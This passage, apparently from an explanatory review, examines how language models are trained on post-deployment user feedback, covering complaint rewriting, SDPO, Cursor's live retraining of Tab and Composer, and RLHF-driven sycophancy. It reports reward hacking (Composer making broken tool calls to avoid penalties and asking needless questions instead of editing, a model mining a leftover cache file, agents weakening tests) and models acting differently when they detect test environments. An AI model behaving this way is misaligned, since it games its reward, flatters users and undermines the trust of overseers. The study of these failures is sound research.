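The 77.9% on AlpacaEval comes from a different method, which needs no follow-up message. The model writes 64 answers to a prompt, a reward model given the user's persona scores them, and DPO trains the model on the best and worst. A generic reward with no persona reached 77.0%, so the persona added only 0.9 points. Both figures are adjusted for length because LLM judges tend to favour long answers. Without the adjustment, the version with the persona led 83.4% to 73.3%, which suggests that it had mainly learned to write longer answers.

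Jin and colleagues also tested rewriting on reasoning. They had no public record of real users correcting a model's reasoning, so they simulated the users. They took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. The simulated user pointed to the first wrong step, with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but didn't say how to fix it. Training on the rewrites, without personas, raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Accuracy also improved on science questions, although the training conversations were all about mathematics.

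This is encouraging, but these users always knew where the mistake was, while people who need help with a mathematics problem often don't. On these benchmarks, the researchers compared the trained model only with the original, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the comments and how much from training on second attempts.

### Getting the correction from a stronger model

Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether the content of a complaint helps. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints. For one set of new answers it saw only the prompt, and for the other it also saw the original answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each set. As a control, they did the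 same with randomly chosen prompts.

They evaluated the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which uses long, detailed requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers. These are the results for training on WildChat:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
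| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random prompts, new answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Prompts with complaints, new answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Same prompts, answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three training methods, using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below its starting score. Mistral still improved a lot on WildBench, but it had started from a very low score and was learning from a much better model. With LMSYS conversations, using the complaint helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench.

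Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench prompts already spell out what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow these prompts less closely. Their reward-model comparisons support this explanation. When the reward model was given both the prompt and the complaint, it scored the answer that used the complaint higher than the one written from scratch in 44% of WildChat cases. When it was given only the prompt, it did so in 9%. So the revised answers were often poor answers to the original prompt, even though training paired them with that prompt.

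For the user who wanted her pasta recipe to be vegan, a vegan recipe answers both of her messages together. But a model trained to give that recipe in reply to her first message learns to offer vegan pasta to people who haven't asked for it. The YES-or-NO complaint doesn't have this problem because it repeats an instruction already in the prompt.

The researchers also tried ignoring the content of the feedback and training with KTO, using only praise or complaint as the label. This barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score. Mistral improved, but much less than it did from imitating GPT-4o-mini.

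### Comparing probabilities with and without the complaint

Kleine Buening and colleagues don't need a new answer at all. A model can usually see what was wrong with its answer once the complaint is in front of it, so they calculate how likely the model would have been to write the same answer if it had known what the user was going to say. They do this for every token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step:

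A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here x is the conversation up to the prompt, o is the user's next message, y_i is the token in question and y_<i is the part of the answer before it. Suppose the model gave a comma after "YES" a probability of 60%, but only 5% when the complaint was included in its input. Then A is ln(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, and training makes the comma much less likely. If the probability of "YES" itself rose from 90% to 95%, its A is about +0.05 and training hardly changes it. A single low score for the whole answer would have made the correct word less likely along with the unwanted ones.

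The algorithm, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt, and the software records the probability of each token.
2. The user replies. If she leaves instead, there is nothing to learn from.
3. The same model recalculates the probability of each token in its answer, with the reply added to the prompt as guidance.
4. A policy-gradient update uses A_i as the advantage of each token.

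Distillation means training one model to match another's probabilities. Here the teacher is the same model with the user's reply in its prompt, and on average the updates move the model towards what the teacher would have written. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related method in which the model actually writes a second answer after a critique, and training makes its first answers more like the second ones.

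Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO maximises the user's unstated reward. One assumption is that the model updates on the user's reply by Bayes' rule, which is hard to reconcile with how the method works. Under Bayes' rule, the complaint "I said YES or NO only" is evidence that the answer broke the instruction, so it should make the comma more likely. The prompt instead tells the model to use the reply as a guide to what to write. The main support for SDPO is therefore its results.

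They trained four models on about 50,000 replies from 14,000 conversations in WildFeedback, a roughly 3% subset of WildChat that favours conversations with corrections and complaints. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the four models learned from complaints about other models. This means the data wasn't on-policy, which the algorithm strictly requires it to be. The table shows scores before and after training.

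| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

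All four models improved on AlpacaEval and on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit. Qwen3-4B had by far the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but lost 1.2 points on ArenaHard's hard prompts, which are mostly mathematics and coding. Many of the other changes are only a few tenths of a point and could be chance. Still, training on raw conversations with no labels did notably little damage. Simply training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the same conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9 and made it worse on all the other tests.

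Selecting the conversations mattered too. With a random WildChat sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6, and lost 0.6 on the hard prompts. User replies unrelated to the answer seem mostly harmless. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the advantages were close to zero. Occasionally they were slightly positive, so a change of subject can count as mild approval.

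One weakness of the formula is that it doesn't check whether the user is right. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) raises this problem for self-distillation in general, since training can reinforce tokens that the teacher favours even when the answer is wrong. If a user "corrects" a date that was already right and the model accepts the correction, SDPO will make the wrong date more likely next time. *Self-Distilled RLVR* proposes using a checkable reward to decide whether an answer was good, and the teacher only to divide the credit among its tokens, but most conversations have no such check. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

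The method may also miss useful information in the feedback. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) found only modest improvements from this kind of self-distillation in agents (models that take actions and observe the results). It recommends also training the model to predict the feedback.

### Is the feedback noisy, or are the judges wrong?

Liu and colleagues concluded that user feedback is a noisy learning signal. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued that the feedback is good and that LLM judges fail to recognise the improvements it produces. They tested whether a model revises an answer better when it can see the feedback, but they didn't train a model on it.

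In one experiment, researchers planted errors in strong answers to 500 difficult prompts. For example, they deleted the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user account instead of only the inactive ones. A model wrote a short complaint about each error. The other experiment used 1,000 real complaints. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) each revised the answers with and without the complaint, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision fixed the problem.

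On the real complaints, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. On the planted errors, the large model went from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the small one improved by more than 30 points. Even a complaint that the answer was wrong, with no further detail, helped a little, perhaps because it prompted the model to recheck its answer.

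Gemini 3.1 Pro then chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The table covers only cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not, so Gemini should always have chosen the one made with feedback.

| Complaints and reviser | Cases | Chose the fixed answer | Chose the unfixed answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, large model | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
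| Real, small model | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |
| Planted, large model | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted, small model | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |

When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. But a model revising without feedback tends to polish the style and formatting, and the judge often seems to have rewarded those changes and missed the error. Judges also did worse on errors they would have struggled to find themselves. When Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions of the planted errors, it chose the fixed answer only 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the stronger Gemini model.

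How reliable this result is depends on how accurately the measure identifies fixed answers, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked by hand. Human annotations agreed with the measure well on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but much less on real complaints (kappa 0.24, from 63 cases). So in some of the cases where the judge appeared to choose the unfixed answer, the label may have been wrong and the judge right.

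The measure also favours the model that was given the complaint, because success means doing what the complaint asked. The rise from 70% to 89% shows that a model does what a user wants more often when it is given that information. This is useful for the next reply, but it is weak evidence that the revised answer is better overall.

The planted errors are much better evidence that LLM judges overlook real corrections. But the large model's 205 cases were only about a tenth of the total, because it usually found the error without help. The complaints were also accurate by design, because they came from the same model that planted the errors.

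This can explain part of what Liu and colleagues found, since their reward model may have scored corrections too low when it compared the new answers directly. It explains the WildBench results less convincingly, because GPT-4 was scoring answers to new questions there, with no earlier complaint to take into account. A bias towards polish could still have contributed, but the mismatch between revised answers and original prompts seems at least as likely a cause. To find out, someone would have to train models on the corrections and have people or programs check the results. IFEval is a partial test of this kind, and Kleine Buening and colleagues found gains of 0.2 to 1.3 points on it.

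Other evidence also suggests that users' messages are informative in bulk. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models trained directly on feedback from real conversations, without preference pairs. The models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, matched or beat conventional ones, including some with 70 billion. They were especially good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers attributed this to users complaining about long but wrong answers.

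### When users say thank you for a failure

Some errors in interpreting feedback don't average out. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a 0.6-billion-parameter model that shopped for simulated users in an online store. Each night, the model trained on the attempts that seemed successful based on users' reactions. When it trained instead on attempts that had actually succeeded, its score on a fixed test rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

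Kongsilp then used a separate model to score the reactions of users who were often polite when the shopping model failed. One user thanked the shopping model warmly for trying, although it had bought nothing, and left. The separate model gave this reaction its top score. In three of five runs, one to three messages like this on the first night were enough to teach the shopping model to finish without buying anything. The shopping model's score fell to 3 or lower the next day and never recovered.

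A new version of the reader first checked whether the message contained a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and messages from users who had given up for success, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of the five runs scored 53–60, close to the 63 reached by training on true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after one misread message. By day 60, the other four had also dropped, to 9–22. Their training examples were still mostly correct, but the stricter reader had accepted very few.

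Interpreting users' reactions more accurately can't help if users don't know whether the system did what they asked. In a second simulation, customers asked an agent to change bookings and orders but couldn't see whether it had made the changes. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures that customers had thanked the agent for.

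The models were very small and the users were simulated, and one thank-you would do less harm if a developer trained on thousands of conversations at once. But more data wouldn't remove the bias, because politeness skews every misreading in the same direction. The distinction between what users can and can't see also matters in ordinary chat. Anyone can tell that an answer is longer than YES or NO, but the woman who has fallen out with her friend can't yet tell whether the advice is good, only whether it is what she wanted to hear.

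### Lessons for everyone and lessons for one user

Even an accurate complaint may apply only to the person who wrote it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that only 47.9% of real complaints should affect the answer for every user who asks the same question. They counted a complaint as general if it identified a factual or logical error, a safety problem or missing information that anyone would need, and counted requests such as "make it shorter" as personal. If a developer trained a general model on every complaint, more than half of them would teach it individual tastes and circumstances.

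Developers can filter out complaints that reflect personal taste, and those with millions of conversations can discard half their data and still have enough. But judging complaints one at a time can miss tastes that most people share. Jin and colleagues had a model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their messages. About 85% seemed to prefer a serious, professional tone and only 5% a casual one, so a general model could reasonably learn to use a serious tone. Half seemed to prefer full answers and 36% concise ones. Training everyone's model on requests for more detail would make it worse for about a third of users.

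The alternative is to keep personal complaints and connect them to the person, as Jin and colleagues do with personas. Adding a persona to the prompt raised the original Llama's personalisation score by only 1.6 points. For the model trained on rewrites, the gain was 7.9 points, from 54.6% to 62.5%, so training had taught it to use the persona. It also became slightly worse at following instructions. Training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount from ten. However, the judge scored personalisation against a summary written with the same prompt as the training personas, so the test wouldn't reveal whether those summaries misdescribed users.

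Kleine Buening and colleagues go further by adapting the model's weights to one user. They simulated a user who liked concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners, and trained Qwen3-4B on that user's replies. After 50 exchanges (about three updates), a judge preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. After 200 exchanges the figure was over 95%, at least as good as the result of describing the user's tastes in the prompt. When the simulated user switched to the opposite tastes after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. In another test, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones.

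Real users would be harder to learn from than the simulated ones, which replied to every answer and never contradicted their profile. The same model also played the user and judged the result. A person who complains once a week would need about a year to supply 50 replies. Separate weights for each user are also more expensive to store and run than a persona of a few lines. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents software for training personal agents this way. Users' devices send their conversations to a server, which trains the model in the background. The software extracts both an evaluation of what the agent did and directions for doing it differently.

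Personal training also removes the safeguard of pooling complaints from many people, which ensures that one person's unreasonable demand has little effect. If the woman with the unreliable friend objects each time an answer mentions the friend's side, a model that adapts to her in 50 exchanges will soon stop mentioning it.

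## Retraining every few hours on live use

A developer can also pool many users' reactions and still update a model several times a day. The best-documented case is Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Its engineers described how they trained two models: Tab, which completes code as people type, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole requests. They reported the company's own product figures, without margins of error. SpaceX has since bought the company, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, and the editor is now called Grok Build, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

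### When Tab should suggest something

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts what they will do next. The programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody could guess what the programmer wants, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

One way to decide whether to show a code suggestion is to use a separate filter. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training Tab itself to make this decision, using the policy gradient.

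In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if p, its chance of being accepted, is above 25%. Suppose Tab shows 100 suggestions that each have a 40% chance of acceptance. About 40 are accepted, for a reward of 0.75 each, and 60 are not, for a reward of −0.25 each. The total is 15, or 0.15 per suggestion. If the chance is 10%, the total is 7.5 − 22.5 = −15, or −0.15 per suggestion, so showing nothing is better. A developer who wanted a threshold of 40% would use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4. The threshold applies to each suggestion separately, so the average acceptance rate should be higher than 25%.

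The actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for possible jumps to other parts of the code. If the reward didn't depend on size, Tab could get easy rewards by suggesting closing brackets.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions rather than more useful code. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303, while rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

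Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. Its engineers want to shorten this because policy gradient training requires data from the current model (on-policy data), so each update makes the existing data out of date.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor's Composer model reads files, runs commands and edits code, so a user's reaction may concern dozens of steps. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a retraining cycle that takes about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Cursor then updates all the model's weights and tests the new version for serious regressions, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the results are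 good, it releases that version and starts again.

Most of Composer's training still happens in simulated coding environments. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains one reason in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and the developer can compare the attempts, but a real user sees only one. If that attempt fails, the model may have done badly or the task may have been very hard, so live training needs large batches to average out differences in difficulty.

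Live failures also waste a real person's time. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, adds that people won't use a bad model, so it has to be good before it can get any feedback.

Live use provides real users, who are much harder to simulate than a computer. In Cursor's A/B testing of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, and the faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. Kept edits are also an imperfect measure, because if Cursor counts them as a share of all edits, a model could raise the figure by avoiding difficult ones.

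### Two ways to avoid a penalty

At one point Composer learned to avoid difficult edits, one of two reward hacks that Jackson and colleagues describe. The other involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received the negative reward.

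This behavior doesn't require a plan, although the engineers call it deliberate. Valid attempts at hard tasks often failed, so training made such attempts less likely. Nothing made broken calls less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, broken calls could become more likely as valid attempts became less likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and treating them as failures.

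The second hack arose because part of the reward depended on the code that Composer edited. A bad edit lowered the reward, but asking a clarifying question didn't. Composer started asking questions instead of making risky changes, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised, but it hasn't published the new formula.

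Tab's reward has the same structure, since Tab scores 0 for staying silent and less than 0 for a bad suggestion. That works for Tab because the programmer didn't ask for a suggestion and can keep typing without one. Someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug needs the bug fixed. A question is useful if the request is ambiguous, but the reward has to distinguish between necessary questions and those that only let Composer avoid the work. Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions, by contrast, asked too few questions.

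### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because a model can exploit faults anywhere in the system that collects and scores the data. But they argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users want working code and will object if they don't get it, which helps reveal the fault the model exploited.

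Some hacks depend on a simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which an agent removes a feature from a program and the model has to rebuild it, with automatic tests providing the reward. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out part of the deleted code. That trick wouldn't work if a user asked for a new feature, because there would be no deleted version to find. Cassano also reports that models can sometimes tell when an environment is fake and behave differently there, a problem that training on real work avoids.

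But Cursor's two live examples don't support the argument well. Users may have noticed when broken tool calls left their work undone, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so no complaint could affect the reward. Monitoring exposed both the needless questions and the hacks in simulated training.

The argument also requires users to notice the failure. They will usually notice a broken button, but they may not notice that an agent has introduced a security hole or made a failing test pass by weakening the test. If they keep the edit, the system counts it as a success. Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked an agent for changes it had never made. Jackson and colleagues are right that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward truly captures what users want, but reward hacking happens because the reward doesn't fully capture that.

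### Training on the code that users leave behind

A rejected suggestion shows that Tab was wrong but not what it should have written. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) get this information from the code that users eventually write. They tested the method on code completion in Tencent's CodeBuddy.

When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, it records the code just before and after the cursor. It waits until the user moves to another file or changes that surrounding code, then treats whatever is now between those two pieces as the right answer. This may be much longer than one suggestion should be, so a language model trims it to the next logical piece, such as a line or a function call. Further checks remove faulty code and passwords. The training data also includes one empty example for every ten that contain code, to teach the model when to suggest nothing. The researchers then train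 a model of about 7 billion parameters to imitate the examples, without reinforcement learning.

| Users | Suggestions accepted | Share of code written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud staff, over five months | 25.7% → 35.7% | 35.2% → 38.3% |
| External users | 25.01% → 37.55% | 36.05% → 40.58% |

A model can raise its acceptance rate just by making fewer suggestions. Here the AI also wrote a larger share of the code (second column), so it probably became more useful. External users saw gains in every programming language reported, which suggests that the AI hadn't merely learned the habits of Tencent's own programmers.

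The main CodeBuddy experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 examples rather than a rapid feedback loop like Cursor's. Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement over the five months to better ways of extracting, cleaning and mixing the data. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users making an average of 273 requests each, so 50,000 examples were less than 2% of one day's requests. Careful selection seems to have mattered more than constant retraining. More data did help in a separate offline test on Python, which used 30,000 to 200,000 examples.

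The final code isn't always good code. Dong and colleagues worry that a programmer may accept a temporary workaround to meet a deadline. Accepted suggestions also become part of the final code, so an error the user missed could become a training example. The method would be even harder to use for advice, where there may be no single right answer and the user doesn't have to produce an answer at all.

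### Slower loops outside coding

Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. The programmer can run the code, has to work with the result, and leaves a record by keeping or changing it. A few robotics tasks have a similar advantage. According to *Physical AI* (2026), robots have learned best from their own experience where success is easy to detect, as in grasping, since a robot can tell whether it is holding an object. The woman who has fallen out with her friend can't test a chatbot's advice before using it. If the friendship recovers a month later, the chatbot's developer will probably never know, and she may not know whether the advice helped.

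*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer support pilot at Airbnb in which 40 staff judged suggested replies while handling more than 5,000 cases. They chose between two replies, recorded whether they would use one, and marked which help documents were relevant or missing. Collecting this feedback during live work cut the time needed to update the models from three months to weeks. Staff adopted 4.5% more suggestions after the training. However, about 60% of the gain in helpfulness came from older annotations collected outside live work.

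The Airbnb team also found that preferred replies weren't always well supported. The citation score measures how closely the documents the model cites match those a person chose.

| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Clearly preferred replies | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Preferred replies that staff also adopted | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Using only adopted replies reduced the gain in helpfulness but improved the citations. Staff are probably more careful about what they send to a customer than about which of two drafts they like. Zhao and colleagues also got better results by mixing old and new data than by training only on the latest, so developers who update often may get worse results if they leave out older data.

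Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model at Meta to write ads that people would click. They fitted a reward model to pairs of old ads that differed only in their text. In a ten-week A/B test with about 35,000 advertisers, those given the new model had a 6.7% higher click-through rate than those given a model trained only to imitate selected ads. The researchers would have preferred to train on purchases, but these were too infrequent. They trained the model in one round on historical data rather than in a continuous loop.

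Many products don't have enough users for rapid updates. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes an internal NVIDIA assistant that had 800 weekly users and collected a total of 1,224 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The team traced only about 42 of the 495 thumbs-down to the two faults it had set out to fix. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a typical production system uses reinforcement learning for only a small, well-measured part of its decisions. Tab fits this description, but Composer's task is much broader.

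Even measuring an improvement in conversation takes time. Li's *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) explains that Meta can test only a limited number of changes to its assistant because each experiment needs users and time to produce a result. The A/B test of the mental-health chatbot Ash lasted three weeks, long enough for about 100 of Composer's retraining cycles. Zhu and colleagues assigned about 6,700 users to each version and found that the share who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, while time spent in conversation didn't change.

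Return visits also show less about whether an AI helped than edits that users keep. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 people and found that those who used social chatbots most intensively at the start also tended to use them more for companionship later. It also linked sustained companionship use with lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This doesn't prove that the chatbots caused harm, but it is another reason not to retrain a companion chatbot every few hours to increase return visits.

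### When tasks last for hours

Coding will lose some of its speed advantage as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in every few hours or less often, and to judge a finished result instead of each edit. They think this feedback will be less frequent but clearer. Cassano says Cursor was still shortening its cycle while it worked out the right settings, but would eventually have to lengthen it again.

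If a task takes six hours and Cursor releases a new model every five, the user's feedback will always be about an old version. Training only on feedback that arrives within five hours would leave out the longest tasks, and the model might improve at quick fixes but not at large projects. Waiting for feedback on long tasks would solve this, but Cursor would update the model less often.

It is also harder to tell which step caused the result. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, one of them to a tool that doesn't exist, and still finish the job. The final reward would barely discourage that mistake. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor addressed this by inserting a hint where the error occurred, such as a list of the available tools. This works like SDPO, with the hint in place of a user's reply, but it applies only to that step, and someone or something must identify the mistake first.

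Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* describes a model for long tasks beyond coding, in fields including finance and law, that Cursor trained jointly with SpaceX's AI unit. The model's training data included trillions of tokens from developers' work with coding agents. Mistakes in legal work can take longer to find than bugs in code, which a programmer can often find by running the program. A lawyer may not discover a bad clause until the contract is in dispute, long after the model that wrote it has been replaced.

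## Why training on approval rewards agreement

People often have to judge answers they can't test, but they can tell straight away whether an answer agrees with them, and this affects which one they choose. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined human preference data for the cause of sycophancy. As Shapira and colleagues recount, it found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

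Shapira and colleagues have since worked out how RLHF can amplify this preference for agreement. Raters' comparisons reflect the preference, the reward model learns it from them, and training against that reward model then makes the chatbot agree more often than it did before.

### How a small preference grows

Suppose a user mentions, wrongly, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Let A be 1 for an answer that goes along with this and 0 for one that corrects it. In the exact solution for RLHF, the weight that multiplies an answer's old probability is e^(t·r), where r is the answer's reward and t is the tilt strength. The tilt strength equals 1/β, so a weaker KL penalty means a larger t. Shapira and colleagues prove that

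new agreement rate − old agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(t·r)) / Z

where Z is the average weight. Covariance (Cov) is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and both it and Z refer to the old model's answers. In words, training makes agreement more common if the old model's agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than its corrections.

Say the old model agrees with the user 20% of the time, agreement earns one extra unit of reward, and t is 1. Agreeing answers have a weight of e, about 2.72, and corrections have a weight of 1. The new agreement rate is

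(0.2 × 2.72) / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 40%

The covariance formula gives the same result. 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.72 − 1) is about 0.275, and dividing by the average weight of 1.34 gives a rise of 20 percentage points. If the old model agreed only 2% of the time, the rate would rise to 5%, because there would be few agreeing answers to favour.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model already confident of the facts is largely safe from this effect, but this is true only when t is small. At t = 10 (β = 0.1), the model that initially agreed 2% of the time would agree more than 99% of the time.

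A gap of one unit of reward is also large, since it means raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time. But even a mild preference can make a model agree much more often. If raters chose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, the gap would be only 0.2, yet at t = 10 a model that started out agreeing 20% of the time would end up agreeing 65% of the time.

Training can increase agreement even when agreeing answers have a lower average reward than corrections. For example, nine in ten agreeing answers might be polished and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the polished answers score 0.4 above a correction and the crude ones 4.6 below, so the average for agreeing answers is slightly below that of a correction. Very weak training would therefore reduce agreement a little. By t = 1, however,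 training has nearly eliminated the crude answers and favours the polished ones, so agreement rises from 20% to 25%. At t = 10 it reaches 93%.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken belief or challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

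That is a worrying share for questions with known answers, although the rewards favoured correction on most prompts. The researchers had also told the model which side to take, so its answers may differ from those it would normally write.

They then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the software returns the one with the highest reward. If 20% of answers agreed with the user and those answers always scored highest, the best of four would agree 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). In the experiment, increasing N raised agreement on prompts where the reward tilted towards it and lowered agreement on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised model it came from.

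### A penalty for agreement

A developer could cancel the tilt by subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising:

λ = (1/t) · ln(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average weight of the old model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average weight of its corrections. In the Sydney example, λ is ln(2.72/1) = 1. Subtracting 1 from the reward for agreement gives both kinds of answer the same reward, so the model goes back to agreeing 20% of the time. The researchers prove that, of all the policies that don't increase agreement, this one stays closest to the ordinary RLHF result. For example, it still favours clear corrections over muddled ones.

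The penalty doesn't remove the initial 20%. Calculating the penalty separately for each prompt would also be impractical, so the researchers propose a single value for all prompts with false beliefs. This controls only the average, so agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell enough on others.

Detecting agreement is harder because a program has to recognise which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. Otherwise, it will penalise the model for agreeing with users who are right. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and an answer can support a belief by leaving out the evidence against it. If the program missed such answers, training would favour them. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement score.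 But nobody has shown that the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

### When users judge answers to their own questions

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. The second cause should be strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that training on such judgments produces more sycophancy than training on judgments from independent raters.

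If this conjecture is right, it matters a great deal for feedback after release, because almost every thumbs-up comes from the person who asked. A woman who asks about a friend who keeps cancelling plans is judging an answer about her own conduct, while an independent rater has no stake in the quarrel. OpenAI has said it gave short-term feedback too much weight in the GPT-4o update, which fits the conjecture but could have other explanations.

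A developer could test whether training on approval rewards agreement by having users and independent raters judge the same pairs of answers, then training a reward model on each group's judgments. Independent raters wouldn't remove the bias completely, because many would share a common misconception and some would still reward the kinder answer.

### Is preference training really the cause?

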